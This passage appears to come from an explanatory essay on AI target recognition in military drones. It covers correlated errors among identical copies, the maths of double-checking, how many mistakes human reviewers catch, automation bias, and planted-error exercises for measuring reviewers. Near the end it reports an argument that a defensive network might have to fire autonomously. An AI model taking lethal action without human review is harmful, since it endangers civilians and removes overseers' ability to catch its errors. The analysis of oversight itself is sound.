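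Two systems with equal accuracy can also cause very different harm, because labelling a tractor as a tank is far worse than mistaking one enemy tank for another. The number of objects checked matters too. An analyst who checks 1,000 objects a day and wrongly flags 1% of them raises ten false alarms. Software that checks 100,000 and wrongly flags 0.5% has half the false-alarm rate but raises 500. It will also find targets that the analyst never had time to look for, so a fair comparison has to count both the false alarms and the extra targets found.

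### The same mistake in every copy

Critics also object that every copy of a recogniser makes the same mistakes. Suppose 100 analysts each see a new kind of tractor, and each has an independent 5% chance of calling it a tank. About five will be wrong, and more than ten will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If 100 drones carry the same recogniser, with the same 5% chance of error, and always give the same answer, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are. The average is five mistakes in both cases, but the drones could attack 100 tractors in one day.

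Shared errors also weaken double-checking. If two observers each have an error rate p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two observers are each wrong with probability p = 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25% when their errors are independent and 1.7% when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3. When ρ is 1, the chance is 5%, so a second drone with the same software would not catch any of the first one's errors.

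In practice the correlation is below 1, because two drones rarely see identical images. A second view from another side can change the answer, and GPT-6-Astra correctly identified more civilian cars when it combined several views. People's errors are also correlated. Analysts learn from the same handbooks and use the same databases, and at Minab one outdated record misled everyone who relied on it.

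Identical software has advantages too. A test of one copy applies to all of them, whereas a test of one analyst reveals little about the next. A correction can also reach every drone. An army still should not rely on the average alone, and a second check works best with a different sensor, a separately trained model or a person, but the objection does not show that recognisers make more mistakes than people.

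### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the software's mistakes they will catch, because the reviewer and the software may struggle with the same images. Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 200 images. In 120 of them, haze hides so much detail that a reviewer catches only half the mistakes. The other 80 are clear pictures of unfamiliar vehicles, and the reviewer catches 95% of those mistakes. In total, the reviewer catches 136 of the 200 mistakes, or 68%. Review should therefore work better when a vehicle looks unfamiliar than when haze hides its details.

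That assumes the reviewer examines each image independently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output and check it less, especially when work is fast and the system combines several steps into one recommendation. They do not measure how often this happens in targeting. The officer who told Manson he accepted one recommendation after another fits their description, but his account does not show how many were wrong. If bias cut the reviewer's catch rate from 68% to 20%, then 160 of the 200 mistakes would get through instead of 64.

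Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. At one minute per target, reviewing 1,000 recommendations would take one person almost 17 hours. Kuntz argues that a network built to stop a large invasion might have to fire autonomously because people could not keep up. Reviewers also won't find targets that the software missed unless someone watches the unmarked video as well.

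Armies could measure how well human reviewers catch errors by planting wrong labels among real recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they caught 70% of 300 independent planted errors, the true rate for that kind of error and workload would probably be within about five points of that figure. The exercise should also count how many correct labels the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It would have to run at the pace of a real operation, and reviewers who know about the planted errors may check more carefully than they normally would.
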